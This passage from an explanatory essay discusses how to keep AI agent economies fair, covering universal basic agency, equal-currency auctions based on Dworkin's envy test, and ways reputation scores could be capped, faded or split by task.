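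Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, a guarantee that would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could provide the agents or subsidise private ones, though relying on a single supplier could lock people in. The guarantee would narrow the gaps in availability and, to some extent, quality, but it would not affect how many agents the richest owners run.

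### Equal currency for everyone

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that users' purchasing power be equalised, rather than their agents. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction to distribute resources fairly.

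The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and ten hours of computing and ten dataset licences are for sale. Ana wants only computing and Ben wants only data, so each buys all ten units of one kind at ten credits a unit. Ben could have had Ana's ten hours for the same 100 credits, but he preferred the licences. If Ben had started with 200 credits and both had wanted only computing, he would have got twice as many hours as Ana, and the result would have failed the test because she would have envied him.

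Tomašev and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They add that people who have no agent, or don't want to take part, need some other way to have their preferences counted. One person could also claim many allotments through fake identities, so they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people already verified.

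Reputation could undo the equality even if everyone takes part. The same paper predicts that agents that contribute more will charge more and attract more work as their reputations grow. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each, and Ben pays Ana's agent, which has an excellent reputation, 50 credits a month for services. If both then spend all their credits on computing at the next auction, Ana's 150 credits get her 7.5 of the ten hours, and Ben's 50 get him 2.5. With equal credits, each would have received five. The extra computing can improve her agent's work and raise its score, which brings in more credits.

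Dworkin's principle allows some of these differences, because the auction should reflect people's choices but not advantages they started with. If Ana's agent has a good reputation because she spent her evenings improving it, her extra hours result from her choice. If she could afford a better model, or got lucky with her first ten reviews, the equal allotment has only delayed the inequality. A score can't separate these causes, because a good review looks the same whether it came from effort, money or luck.

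### Caps, fading and separate scores

Operators could limit the effect at the auction or in the score itself. The simplest auction cap would let people spend only their monthly allotment there and use other money for services. Ana and Ben would then each get five hours a month, although Ana could still spend her earnings on a better model. A looser cap of 120 credits would give her about seven hours and Ben three.

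Capping the number of reviews that count toward a score would help small owners. If only the latest 50 counted, the Wilson score of the large owner's pooled agent would fall from 0.88 to about 0.79. The small owner's equally good agent would reach the same score after 50 jobs.

Fading old reviews goes further in the same direction. With Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor of 0.9, the pooled agent's Beta score would average about 0.83 despite its 1,000 reviews, the same as the score of a newcomer with nine good reviews out of ten. But one failure would lower the pooled agent's score to 0.76, so buyers would often switch between equally good agents for no good reason.

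Separate scores for each kind of task would help the small owner less. If the large owner's 1,000 jobs were spread evenly over ten kinds of task, its pooled agent would have 100 reviews in each and a Wilson score of about 0.83, still far above the small owner's 0.60. The small owner might not get more work, either. If the large owner ran ten agents in each category and buyers chose evenly among all candidates, the small owner would get one job in 11 in its own category, or one in 110 overall, compared with one in 101 if there were a single category. Separate scores help most when the small owner specialises in something the large one has ignored, as agents did in the gig market of Chiu and colleagues.

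Capping each owner's total share of the work would address quantity more directly, but the operator would need to know who owns each agent. Proof of personhood would stop one person from claiming 100 allotments under false names, but a company could still pay 99 other people for theirs.
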